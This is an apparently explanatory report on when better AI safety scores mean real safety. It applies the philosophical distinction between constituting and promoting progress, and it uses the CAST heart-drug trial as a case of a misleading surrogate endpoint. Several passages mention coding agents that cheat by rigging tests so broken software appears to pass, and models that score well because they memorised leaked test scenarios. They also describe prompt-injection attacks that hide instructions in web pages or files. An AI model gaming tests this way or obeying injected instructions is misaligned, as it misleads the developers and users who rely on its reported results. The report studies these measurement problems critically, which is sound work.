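# When a better safety score means a safer AI system: safety gains, steps toward them, and the validity of safety metrics

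## What a safety score measures and what it stands for

A safety metric is a number reported as evidence of how safe an AI system is, such as the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses or the share of test runs in which a coding agent cheats. Developers publish tables of these numbers with each major model. If a developer reports that its model's rate of bad behaviour has fallen from 10% to 1%, what has become safer?

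The figures are realistic. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests on new models, reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. Both models date from November 2026. In another kind of failure, called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and the AI system obeys them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for an earlier model in the same line as GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that the model's success rate against such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about eighteenfold.

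A developer trains a language model on a very large amount of data, then shapes its behaviour by rewarding the answers it wants (reinforcement learning). Before release, staff and outside testers test the model on standard sets of questions (benchmarks) and deliberately attack it (red-teaming). The public then gets the model as part of a larger system that includes filters and some monitoring of what the model does.

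### Safety as low expected harm

Safety here means low expected harm from a system in use, where expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Some definitions are broader. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, count as AI safety any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or deploying AI systems, including harm from the energy used in training as well as bias, lost privacy and catastrophe. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety more narrowly, as a system's avoidance of *unintended* harmful outcomes. Read strictly, that excludes harm that users cause on purpose. This report includes such harm because refusal tests are largely about it.

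The words "in use" matter. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on decades of engineering work on safety-critical software, and its first premise is that nobody can make an AI system safe by design choices on the model alone. The context of use and the institutions around the system belong in the analysis too. For one type of bad behaviour the sum looks roughly like this:

expected harm per year = uses per year × share of uses that present the risky situation × failure rate in that situation × average harm per failure

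The developer's drop from 10% to 1% estimates the change in only one factor on that line, the failure rate. Expected harm falls tenfold if the other factors stay the same.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) make such an estimate for copyright in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They start with GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate of 0.6% on one benchmark's copyright prompts. They assume that about 1% of queries are attacks of the relevant type, about 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, a medium-sized platform handles some 3.6 million queries a year, and damages average about $31,600. This gives a liability on the order of $10,000 a year. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs are rough. The 1% covers all attempts to get around a model's refusals, so it probably overstates the share aimed at copyright, and what a platform pays in damages differs from what authors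 lose. Still, the benchmark supplied only one of the five factors, and a platform with far more users would owe far more at the same failure rate.

### From harm to a number

A metric's target is what it stands for, and the ultimate target of a safety metric is expected harm. Nobody can observe expected harm directly before a release, so developers measure a proxy, an easier-to-measure quantity that stands in for the target. Usually there are several proxies in a row. Someone picks a type of behaviour that would cause a harm they are worried about, and someone writes test prompts meant to elicit that behaviour. A judge, often another language model, labels each response as acceptable or not, and a script turns the labels into one number. Yu and colleagues call this a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, and an error at any step can make the score a poor measure of expected harm.

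Safety scores usually measure a model's behaviour, which may not match the harm it causes. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test risks that the designers had specified in advance, and only 2 are designed to find risks that nobody had foreseen. A model could therefore get full marks on every specified behaviour and still cause harm in some other way. If a toxicity score drops from 0.48 to 0.23, users do not necessarily experience half as much harm, because researchers have typically never checked the scale against what happens to users. A score can also overstate harm. OpenAI runs many of its tests on the model without the filters that surround it in the product, so some of the failures it counts would never reach users.

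The prompts are a sample, and often an unrepresentative one. OpenAI built its main set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that error rates on the set do not represent average traffic. Such a set is useful for finding faults but less suited to comparing an old model with a new one, because it is made up of the old model's failures. A new model that was no better overall would still score higher, because it would fail on different conversations that are not in the set. Also, 68% of the benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues consist of isolated single exchanges, while much real use runs over many turns.

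A safety score also depends on how accurately the judge labels the model's answers. When Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, their language-model judge agreed exactly with a human expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. Judge errors matter more as the reported rate of bad answers gets smaller. A model that never misbehaves will have a reported rate of about 1% if the judge wrongly flags one good answer in a hundred, and so will a model with a true rate of 2% if the judge instead misses half of the bad answers.

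The last step, turning labels into a single number, loses information about severity. In the same review, 79% of benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, and 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of harm. So the nine failures in ten that disappeared could be the trivial ones. Chance also affects the score. If the developer used 100 prompts, one failure is consistent with a true rate from near zero to about 5%. The fall from ten failures to one would probably still be real, but the developer couldn't tell whether it was threefold or thirtyfold. Few benchmark designers report this kind of uncertainty. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

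### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers claim it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things like personality that they could not check directly. For example, a child who has just moved to a country and is still learning its language may be good at arithmetic but fail an exam made of long word problems, because the exam also tests reading. The child would get a similar mark if they retook the exam a week later, so consistent marks don't show that the exam measures only arithmetic. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about AI benchmarks, which can produce consistent scores while missing part of what they are supposed to cover.

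BBQ, a common test of social bias, seems to measure reasoning ability as well as bias. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason poorly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy matches their ranking on reasoning tests more closely than their ranking on other bias tests. The average correlation with reasoning tests was higher by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers report in recent commercial releases.

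A general tendency to refuse harmful requests seems more likely to be a real attribute, since developers train models to refuse. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether it is a single attribute. They use a strict standard, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in results. They examined the four sets of prompts in HELM Safety, a widely read benchmark suite, that might measure this tendency. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every item and the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, so those sets could hardly distinguish the models. That left HarmBench, with results for 81 models on 398 usable items.

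The HarmBench score probably reflects more than one tendency, because several numbers per model predict which items the model passes better than one number does. On results held back from the fitting, the best one-number account had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.322. The error fell to 0.258 with three separate abilities, one for direct requests, one for requests inside a longer scenario, and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two models with equal HarmBench scores may therefore refuse quite different things. The sample of models is small for so many items, and many of the models are related, so this is weak evidence for exactly three abilities. The evidence for more than one is stronger, because a separate check on the correlations between items pointed the same way.

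The problem extends beyond HarmBench. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models quite differently, and some correlations for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content are near or below zero. When they compared pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, shared use of a language-model judge strongly predicted agreement (a coefficient of 0.526), while a shared concept added nothing once they accounted for the judge. They note that weak agreement does not prove that the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like bias may have many sides. Still, a reader told that "refusal improved" needs to know which test and which judge were used.

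### Optimisation pressure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it their goal. For example, call length may be a decent sign of a call centre's efficiency before the centre starts paying bonuses for short calls. Once it does, calls will get shorter, some because staff solve problems faster and some because they hang up. In AI development, training, selection and research effort can all push a metric in the desired direction, and optimisation pressure is how strongly they do so.

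Developers can put pressure on a safety metric without being dishonest. They may train directly against the behaviour that the test looks for, train five versions of a model and release the one with the best score, or direct their researchers to wherever the score is worst. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and the rise in the model's prompt-injection score to 99.79% comes from evaluations that also use GPT-Red. Some of that rise surely reflects general resistance to hidden instructions, and some may reflect training on one attacker's methods. OpenAI handled the problem better in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. In the fixed sets, half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for a similar reason. Both precautions make the score harder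 to raise without changing the behaviour, but neither removes the pressure, since developers can still work towards the general type of test.

### Three verdicts on a gain

The two percentages are therefore not enough to answer the opening question. A gain on a safety metric may lower expected harm, leave current harm unchanged but make later reductions more likely, or do neither. The first two outcomes match the distinction philosophers of science draw between what constitutes progress and what promotes it.

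Suppose the fall from 10% to 1% is in how often a coding agent cheats, for example by rigging a test so that broken software appears to work. If the agent also cheats less on customers' real projects, and some of that broken software would have hurt people, expected harm has gone down. Evidence for this has to come from real use or something close to it. In OpenAI's simulation on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This simulation is closer to real use than a set of trick prompts, but it still counts flags, and whether fewer flags mean less harm is not yet known.

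Suppose the fall appeared only in a small research model that customers will never use. That makes nobody safer today, but if the training method is sound and other developers can adopt it, later systems may cheat less than they would have without it. To judge that claim, we have to compare the method with what researchers would otherwise have found, and when they would have found it.

Or suppose the test scenarios had leaked into the training data, and the agent learned those scenarios and nothing more general. Then the gain has no value in either sense, and it could do harm if it leads the developer to release a system they would otherwise have held back.

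A single gain can both lower expected harm and make later reductions more likely. For example, a fix to a widely used product protects its users immediately, and if the developer also publishes how the fix works, other developers can build on it.

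## Being progress and promoting progress

Philosophers of science mostly agree that science makes progress but disagree about what progress consists of. For Karl Popper and his followers, science progresses when accepted theories get closer to the truth. For Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan, it progresses when scientists have fewer or less important unsolved problems than before. Alexander Bird thinks progress is the accumulation of knowledge, meaning true beliefs that scientists have good reason to hold. Finnur Dellsén thinks it is an increase in how much of the world people are in a position to understand. Philosophers on every side can say that a better microscope promotes progress without being progress itself, because it may lead to truths, solved problems and knowledge but isn't any of these.

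### From Rowbottom to Dellsén

The distinction between being progress and promoting it seems to start with Darrell Rowbottom. According to Dellsén's *Promoting Scientific Progress*, Rowbottom described in 2008 a hypothetical event that might "only have been responsible for progress" without constituting it. Bird agreed the same year that "we must distinguish what constitutes progress from what promotes it", and used this to rebut one of Rowbottom's objections to Bird's account. Dellsén took up the distinction in 2016 and warned philosophers not to confuse the two, since nearly anything can promote progress.

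According to Dellsén's *Understanding scientific progress* (2021), a change constitutes progress when it is an improvement regardless of what it leads to, and promotes progress when it is an improvement only because it brings about later changes or makes them more likely. For example, a scientist might invent a concept that others later use to state a better theory. The concept arguably wasn't progress by itself, but it promoted progress by helping them reach the theory.

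In 2017, the philosopher Park proposed roughly that promoting progress also counts as progress. On this view, any means to knowledge is progress so long as the episode involved some change in what scientists think. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress, Understanding, and Knowledge*, gives a counterexample in which a funding agency doubles the budget of evolutionary biology on condition that everyone in the field gives up natural selection for intelligent design. If biologists later use the money to learn a great deal, Park has to call the deal progress, even though the only change it made to anyone's theories was for the worse.

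### Promotion as a rise in expected progress

Dellsén's earlier description of promotion, as whatever "facilitates or leads to" progress, is vague. In 2025 he replaced it with a definition that he builds up in steps.

An episode can cause later progress without promoting progress. Suppose scientists botch an experiment, work out what went wrong, run it again properly and learn a lot. The botched run caused the later success. But if they had got it right the first time, they would have moved on to another experiment sooner and learned even more, so the mistake did not promote progress. An episode promotes progress only if more progress follows it than would have happened otherwise.

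To make the comparison, Dellsén uses a function ρ that assigns an amount of progress to any stretch of science. He leaves open what counts as progress, so Popper's followers can use ρ to measure closeness to the truth and Bird can use it to measure knowledge.

There is rarely one definite future on either side of the comparison. Many things might follow an experiment, some much more likely than others, so Dellsén weights the progress in each possible future by its probability and adds up the results. An episode E promotes progress to the extent that the left side of this line exceeds the right:

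Σᵢ ρ(Dᵢ) × Pr(E □→ Dᵢ)  >  Σᵢ ρ(Dᵢ) × Pr(Dᵢ)

Each Dᵢ is one possible future course of science, and Σ sums over all of them. Pr(E □→ Dᵢ) is the probability that this future would come about if E happened, and Pr(Dᵢ) is its probability when we don't assume that E happens. So E promotes progress if it raises the amount of progress we should expect. Dellsén leaves open whether to measure the rise as a difference or a ratio.

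The box-and-arrow symbol means that E itself has to make the difference. Suppose donors who pay for new university laboratories also pay for fountains. Universities with new fountains might then make more discoveries, but the fountains don't promote discoveries, because the same donations paid for both the fountains and the laboratories.

Pr(Dᵢ), on the right side of the line, already includes the chance that E would happen. If everyone was sure that an experiment would go ahead, the two sides are nearly equal, and the experiment seems to promote almost nothing, however useful it was. Comparing E with its absence avoids this problem and is closer to the idea of what would otherwise have happened. The safety example below uses this comparison.

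Dellsén defines promoting progress in two ways, which differ in the probabilities they use. Whether an episode *objectively* promotes progress depends on the real chances, while whether someone can *rationally expect* it to do so depends on the probabilities she reasonably assigns given what she knows. A scientist may have excellent reasons to think that a project will succeed when, for reasons she cannot know, it is almost bound to fail. She was rational to start the project, but it did not objectively promote progress.

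### Doing both, and doing neither

One episode can both be progress and promote it. Dellsén thinks most large advances do both, since people use what they have learned to find out more. Many other things do neither. For example, HMS Beagle, the ship on which Charles Darwin sailed, carried ten guns, but biology would presumably have developed the same way if it had carried nine.

Something that only promotes progress can be more valuable than something that is progress in itself. Randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, are a method, so on most accounts they are not progress in themselves. Yet they have led to so many findings that they have surely contributed more than any one of those findings. Dellsén compares this to money. Even if money is worth having only for the happiness it brings, a large sum can be worth more than a small pleasure.

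Bird's view has shifted, and in a 2022 book he counts both achieving and promoting the aim of science as ways of making progress. Dellsén regards his difference with Bird as one of labels, and offers "progress-a" for achievement and "progress-p" for promotion to anyone who prefers Bird's scheme. Both schemes still need an account of what promotion is. But labels affect what readers understand. If a developer announces "progress on safety" and the word covers both kinds, its customers can't tell whether the product has become less dangerous.

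### Bakshi's objection

Kabir Bakshi, in *on scientific progress*, a draft paper, argues that the distinction is incoherent and should be dropped. He starts from what scientists value. Of the hundred most cited scientific papers, about eighty are about methods or techniques, and the most cited describes a way to measure the protein in a solution. Physicists prize Feynman diagrams, drawings that make calculations about subatomic particles far easier. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator where physicists detected the Higgs boson in 2012, could not have worked without its superconducting magnets. Manufacturers already knew how to make such magnets, so Bakshi argues that building these ones added no new knowledge but clearly moved science forward.

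Defenders of the standard accounts reply that the diagrams and magnets promote progress. Bakshi thinks this reply applies to too many things. Lost battles lead to peace treaties, which free money for research, so the Confederate defeat at Appomattox in the American Civil War also promoted science. If promoting science counts as advancing it, both Appomattox and Feynman diagrams advanced science, and if it doesn't, neither did. Bakshi finds both results unacceptable.

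Bird may avoid this problem by saying that a new technique such as X-ray crystallography counts as a contribution to progress because it is "directly connected" to the goal of science, whereas a large research grant is only indirectly connected. Bakshi replies that nobody has explained what a direct connection is. If it means that knowledge increases, the technique is itself progress and we don't need a separate category for contributions, but if it means only that the technique furthers the goal of science, calling the connection direct adds nothing.

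Instead of the distinction, Bakshi proposes that a development is progress for a group of scientists if it improves their inquiry, given where they currently stand. On this view, we measure progress from a starting point and don't need a final goal.

Dellsén's definition largely answers the charge of incoherence. Bakshi tests the distinction on Bird's wording, which mentions neither probability nor what would otherwise have happened. Dellsén's definition includes both, so every development can be classified by whether it raises expected progress. Appomattox may well have raised it, and saying so is not contradictory.

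The definition does less to explain why Feynman diagrams and Appomattox seem to be different kinds of thing. It can only rank them by how much they help later research, and it might wrongly rank Appomattox higher, because the end of a war could do more for later research than any one technique. Dellsén's 2021 definition covers only "cognitive" changes, roughly changes in theories and other representations of the world. That would exclude the battle, but it would also seem to exclude the magnets. And if almost every event has some tiny effect on later research, hardly anything is strictly irrelevant, and someone has to choose a cut-off.

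This remaining problem matters less for AI safety. Philosophers want to know which events count as advances in science, and it sounds wrong to credit a general with one. Someone who wants less harm from AI should care about anything likely to reduce it, including an election or a change in the price of chips. Bakshi's own proposal would be less useful here, because it would count any improvement in safety research as progress even if no one ended up safer. But his point about starting points still applies. We can say that expected harm has fallen from its present level without describing a perfectly safe system.

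His argument also implies that if nearly anything can promote progress, nearly anyone can claim to be promoting safety. The claim means little unless they say how much they promote it, by what route, and compared with what.

### An auditing tool and a filter

Dellsén and Bakshi discuss the difference between being progress and promoting progress in science. This report extends that distinction to AI safety, where it measures progress by the reduction in expected harm. A change is progress if it lowers expected harm, and it promotes progress if it raises the expected size of later reductions.

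People have made a similar distinction in informal arguments about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In one online exchange, a participant claimed that a training method based on human feedback had brought researchers more than halfway to a solution. A critic replied that the method was at most a sign that researchers were closer to a tool that might help them make progress. The critic still thought this was great, but considered it weak evidence about how hard the real problem is.

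In the example that follows, expected harm means harm per year from AI systems as people use them at the time. If it covered the whole future, it would already include the effect of every later improvement. A tool that made improvements more likely would then lower expected harm immediately, and being progress would be no different from promoting it.

Suppose this harm is 100 units a year, and the field has a 20% chance of later finding a way to halve it. The expected later gain is 20% of 50, or 10 units a year. All the numbers here are invented.

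A research group now builds an auditing tool that finds hidden faults in models. The tool removes no harm by itself, but it raises the chance of the later halving to 35%. The expected later gain rises from 10 to 17.5, so the tool promotes progress by 7.5.

Another group builds a filter that blocks some dangerous outputs and immediately removes 10 units of harm. Maintaining the filter occupies engineers who would otherwise have looked for the deeper fix, so the chance of the halving drops to 10%. Halving the remaining 90 units would save 45, so the expected later gain is 4.5. The filter is itself progress of 10 units but reduces expected later progress by 5.5, for a net expected gain of 4.5.

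| | Expected harm now | Chance of later halving | Expected later gain | Expected harm afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 100 | 20% | 10 | 90 |
| Auditing tool | 100 | 35% | 17.5 | 82.5 |
| Filter | 90 | 10% | 4.5 | 85.5 |

The tool eventually leads to the lower figure, but the filter may still be the better choice because it starts preventing harm sooner. Suppose the halving, if it happens, comes after three years. By then the filter has prevented 30 units of harm and the tool none. From then on the tool prevents 3 more units a year than the filter, so it needs another ten years to catch up. Anyone who expects today's AI systems to be obsolete well before then should probably prefer the filter.

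Diverting the engineers accounts for 4.5 of the 5.5. The other 1 was lost because there was less harm left to halve. Even if the chance had stayed at 20%, the expected later gain would have dropped from 10 to 9. Every real reduction in harm has this effect, and it is no reason to avoid one. The 4.5 is a real loss, and a developer could avoid some of it by hiring more people.

The example also shows that a tool's effect can differ from what its makers expect. They may have good reasons for the figure of 35%, and so be rational to build the tool. But if the tool misses the worst faults, and researchers trust it and stop looking for them, the true chance of the halving might fall to 15%. The expected later gain would then be 7.5, and the tool would have set progress back by 2.5.

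### Why better measurement only promotes safety

Like better measurement in general, the auditing tool does not reduce harm by itself. If a developer believes that its coding agent cheats in 1% of runs, and a better test shows that the true figure is 5%, the agent still cheats as often as it did before the test. Harm falls only when somebody acts on the result, for example by retraining the agent or delaying its release.

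When we ask whether a gain constitutes progress, the probabilities in expected harm have to be the real chances of harm, as they are in Dellsén's objective definition. An audit with a reassuring result changes only our estimate of those chances. If the probabilities were somebody's degrees of belief, the audit would lower expected harm without any change to the system, and it would be strange to call that a safety improvement.

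Philosophers have had a similar argument about evidence. For Bird, scientists have knowledge only if they have good reasons for their beliefs, so gathering evidence supplies part of what progress consists of. Dellsén replies that we can explain the value of evidence without treating it as part of progress. On his view, good evidence promotes progress because it usually leads scientists to truer theories, and sometimes it does so more than any alternative would.

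Bird's view could be applied to safety by saying that a system is safe only if people have good reason to believe it harmless. That may be a sensible standard for approving a product, but it is odd as a definition of safety, because two identical systems in identical use would differ in safety if somebody had tested only one of them.

Evidence can also mislead. Seventeenth-century Europeans had seen many white swans and no black ones, so they had good grounds for the false conclusion that all swans are white. Dellsén thinks misleading evidence promotes progress less than other evidence, or not at all. A misleading safety test can even do harm, if it persuades a developer to release a dangerous system.

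### Gains that nobody can recognise

Laudan raised a problem for every account in which progress depends on the truth. Scientists often can't tell whether a new theory is closer to the truth than the old one, since many successful theories have later turned out to be false. He argued that if scientists can't recognise progress, they can't use it to choose what to work on. Dellsén calls this the accessibility challenge.

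Real safety gains can be hard to detect. Suppose a system causes a serious accident once in every million uses on average, and a new training method halves that rate. Over a million uses, the chance of seeing no accidents is about 37% with the old system and about 61% with the new one, so a developer could easily see none with either and miss the improvement. Harms that take years to appear, or that a system causes only when nobody is checking, would be even harder to detect.

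Laudan's solution was to define progress by the problems scientists solve, whether or not their theories are true, because scientists can recognise when they have solved a problem. The equivalent for safety would be to count a better score as progress in itself. Developers would always know when they had made progress, but an agent that had memorised the test scenarios would count as safer.

Dellsén answers that people can aim at things they can't be certain of reaching. A scientist needs reasonable probabilities to choose the option with the highest expected progress, but she doesn't need to know that it will bring her closer to the truth. An investor likewise buys shares without knowing what they will be worth. This seems right as an account of how to decide, and a developer can choose between the filter and the auditing tool in the same way.

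But in AI safety, the developer's probabilities come largely from the metrics whose validity is in doubt, so a developer who reasons well from poor metrics may fund the wrong work for years. Effort will also tend to move towards gains that show up in the scores, because those are the gains managers and customers can see and reward. This is a good reason to pay for evidence about whether a metric tracks harm, even when the work improves no model. It is also a reason to treat any conclusion that a gain lowered harm as provisional, and to revise it when accident reports or better tests come in.

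### Four questions for each case

We can put the same questions to every reported gain in safety, whether it comes from a drug trial or a language model:

1. Does the gain lower expected harm? Something has to change in what happens to people, beyond the number in the table.
2. Through what link? Someone should be able to describe the steps from the metric to the harm. A higher refusal rate, for example, prevents misuse only if the people a model turns away can't easily get the same help elsewhere.
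3. Does the link survive optimisation pressure? The best evidence comes from measuring the harm itself, or something close to it, after developers have trained or selected models on the metric.
4. What does the gain make likelier than it would otherwise have been? The answer should include bad effects as well as good ones, such as an earlier release or researchers who stop working on a problem they think somebody has solved.

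## A heart drug trial in which the proxy improved and more patients died

In the 1980s, American doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that made their heartbeat more regular, hoping fewer would die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) later showed that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate. Heartbeat regularity was the surrogate endpoint, a measurement researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about.

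### Why doctors suppressed extra beats

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. This damage commonly causes extra beats, in which the left lower chamber contracts before it has time to fill. These beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes unless somebody restores a normal one. Extra beats could therefore plausibly cause deaths, and they were also strongly correlated with them. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports that heart attack survivors with more than ten extra beats an hour had about four times the mortality of other survivors.

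Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients whose irregular rhythms were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. Nobody had yet tested whether the drugs saved lives, but more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, according to Fleming and DeMets's 1996 review of misleading surrogates, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*.

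Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* describes an earlier warning from a 1983 review of trials, which found no evidence that such drugs reduced deaths. People who believed in suppressing abnormal rhythms could still have hoped that newer and stronger drugs would do better.

### The trial

CAST began enrolling patients in 1987. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, an account by the US government institute that sponsored the trial, describes how staff screened patients by recording their heartbeats for at least 18 hours on a portable monitor. Patients qualified if they had six or more extra beats an hour, mild symptoms or none, and a heart that pumped out no more than 55% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. That limit was 40% for patients who had their heart attack at least 90 days earlier.

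Doctors then tried the drugs on each patient, without a placebo. A patient went forward only if a drug removed at least 80% of the extra beats and at least 90% of the short bursts of rapid beats. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this phase. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of them had passed it, and the investigators had randomly assigned these people to active drug or placebo.

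This design isolated the effect of continued treatment, because everyone in both groups had extra beats that a drug could suppress, and the groups differed only in whether they went on taking it.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board looked at the interim data and found, to its surprise, that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count in the 1991 report by Echt and colleagues, after an average of ten months, was as follows:

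| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% with the drug and 3.5% without it, or about one additional death for every 21 people treated. The drug had "worked" for all these patients by the standard doctors were using.

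An ordinary doctor would have had little chance of noticing the harm. Non-fatal problems, including heart failure and new heart attacks, were about equally common in the two groups, so they gave no sign of the danger. When a patient died, the earlier heart attack was an obvious explanation.

The trial continued with moricizine alone and stopped early again. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

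The number of people these drugs killed outside the trial is much less certain. Testing Treatments cites an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States at the peak of the drugs' use. I would not rely on that estimate, because coronary death rates kept falling on their expected trend while sales of the drugs rose and then collapsed. That is hard to reconcile with so many deaths, though the trend could hide a smaller number.

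### A second path from the drug to death

Extra beats did correlate with death, but that correlation came from comparing patients who happened to have many extra beats with patients who had few. Doctors wanted to know what would happen if they removed the beats with a particular drug, and the correlation couldn't tell them because a drug can have other effects. The problem was not construct validity in the sense of a test that measures the wrong thing, since the monitors counted extra beats accurately.

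Echt and colleagues (1991) could not say how encainide and flecainide killed people. Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, proposed that when part of the heart muscle was short of blood, the drugs made episodes fatal that patients would otherwise have survived. The 1991 figures fit this fairly well, since 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo.

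We can roughly limit the size of this second path. If suppressing the beats did no good, the drugs' other effects added 4.8 percentage points to the death rate, which is the difference between the groups. If suppression prevented every rhythm death that would have happened on placebo (2.2% of patients), the other effects added about 7 points. CAST's results are consistent with any value in that range, so they don't settle whether the extra beats cause deaths or are mostly a sign of a badly damaged heart.

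### Prentice's criteria

In April 1989, the same month in which the safety board met, the statistician Ross Prentice published a definition that explains what had gone wrong. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, calls a measurement a surrogate only if a test for "no difference between the treatments" on the measurement is also a valid test for no difference on the true outcome. He turned this into two conditions:

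λ_T{t; S(t), x} = λ_T{t; S(t)}

λ_T{t; S(t)} ≠ λ_T(t)

λ_T is the rate at which the true outcome T, such as death, occurs at time t. S(t) is the patient's record on the surrogate up to time t, and x is the treatment. The upper line requires that once we know a patient's surrogate record, also knowing their treatment doesn't help us predict their risk. The lower line requires that risk depends on the surrogate record.

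A correlation between extra beats and deaths supports only the lower line. If the upper line had also held in CAST, a patient on flecainide and a patient on placebo with the same record of extra beats would have been equally likely to die. Since patients with more extra beats died more often, the group whose extra beats were suppressed should then have had fewer deaths. It had many more, so the upper line was false for these drugs.

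Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how demanding this condition is. Researchers would like to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The condition holds only if the definition of "advanced" is broad enough that the cancers it leaves out rarely kill, and narrow enough that the cancers it includes are equally deadly in screened and unscreened women. Changing the definition to meet one requirement tends to violate the other.

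He was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea, and pointed to a large prevention trial in which the treated group had lower blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less, but deaths from heart disease did not fall as expected. Statisticians later found problems with the criteria. Molenberghs (2002) notes that the criteria are hard to verify and match Prentice's definition only when both endpoints are yes-or-no outcomes.

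### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians now call the pattern in CAST the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with better outcomes, and the treatment still makes outcomes worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together exclude it. Let Y be the outcome and S the surrogate, with higher values better for both, and let a superscript 1 mean treated and 0 untreated:

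- P(Yᵃ > y | Sᵃ = s) increases with s, so patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
- P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every s, so the treatment improves the surrogate, or at least doesn't worsen it, at every level.
- P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s) for every s, so among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients do no worse than untreated ones.

This condition is weaker than Prentice's, which requires that treatment make no difference to the outcome once we know the surrogate. Here, treatment can also have effects that bypass the surrogate, as long as they aren't harmful.

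Encainide and flecainide failed the last condition, which is the one nobody can check quickly. Old patient records can support the link between surrogate and outcome, and a short trial can show that a new drug improves the surrogate. But comparing treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value requires waiting for their outcomes, and the surrogate was used to avoid that wait. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) addresses the case where an earlier study measured both the surrogate and the outcome, a new study measured only the surrogate, and researchers want some assurance that the new treatment isn't harmful.

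*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox can occur even when a treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. For example, a drug might do nothing except change the number of extra beats. If it removes them in the 60 of every 100 patients whose beats are harmless, and adds a few in the 40 whose beats are dangerous, the average count falls but more people die. This is an unlikely explanation of CAST's result, because patients could join the trial only if their extra beats had fallen during the try-out phase.

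*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises the questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele drew from these possibilities to ask about a proposed surrogate. Might the treatment harm people in a way that doesn't involve the surrogate? Might a common cause explain why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated? Might the treatment change the surrogate in one group of people, while the outcome depends on the surrogate in a different group? The answers are partly a matter of judgement, and before CAST a cardiologist could easily have answered "probably not" to the first question.

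### What it takes to trust a surrogate

Blood pressure has a much better record as a proxy than extra heartbeats. Fleming and DeMets describe a large trial in which a treatment programme that began with diuretics, drugs that make the body shed salt and water, cut total mortality by 17% in people with mildly raised blood pressure. A later trial of low-dose diuretics in older people confirmed the benefits for survival, strokes and non-fatal heart attacks. Both trials recorded patients' health outcomes as well as their blood pressure.

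Fleming and DeMets accepted blood pressure as a reliable surrogate for low-dose diuretics, but not for new kinds of drug. By the mid-1990s two newer classes made up nearly half of treatment for high blood pressure, although no completed trial had shown that either prevented heart attacks or deaths in patients with high blood pressure but no heart disease. They were especially worried about one of these classes, calcium channel blockers. Their worry was largely wrong about coronary events, but it took a trial that counted those events to show this. The trial, a large one published in 2002, compared a diuretic with three other classes, and the calcium channel blocker did about as well as the diuretic.

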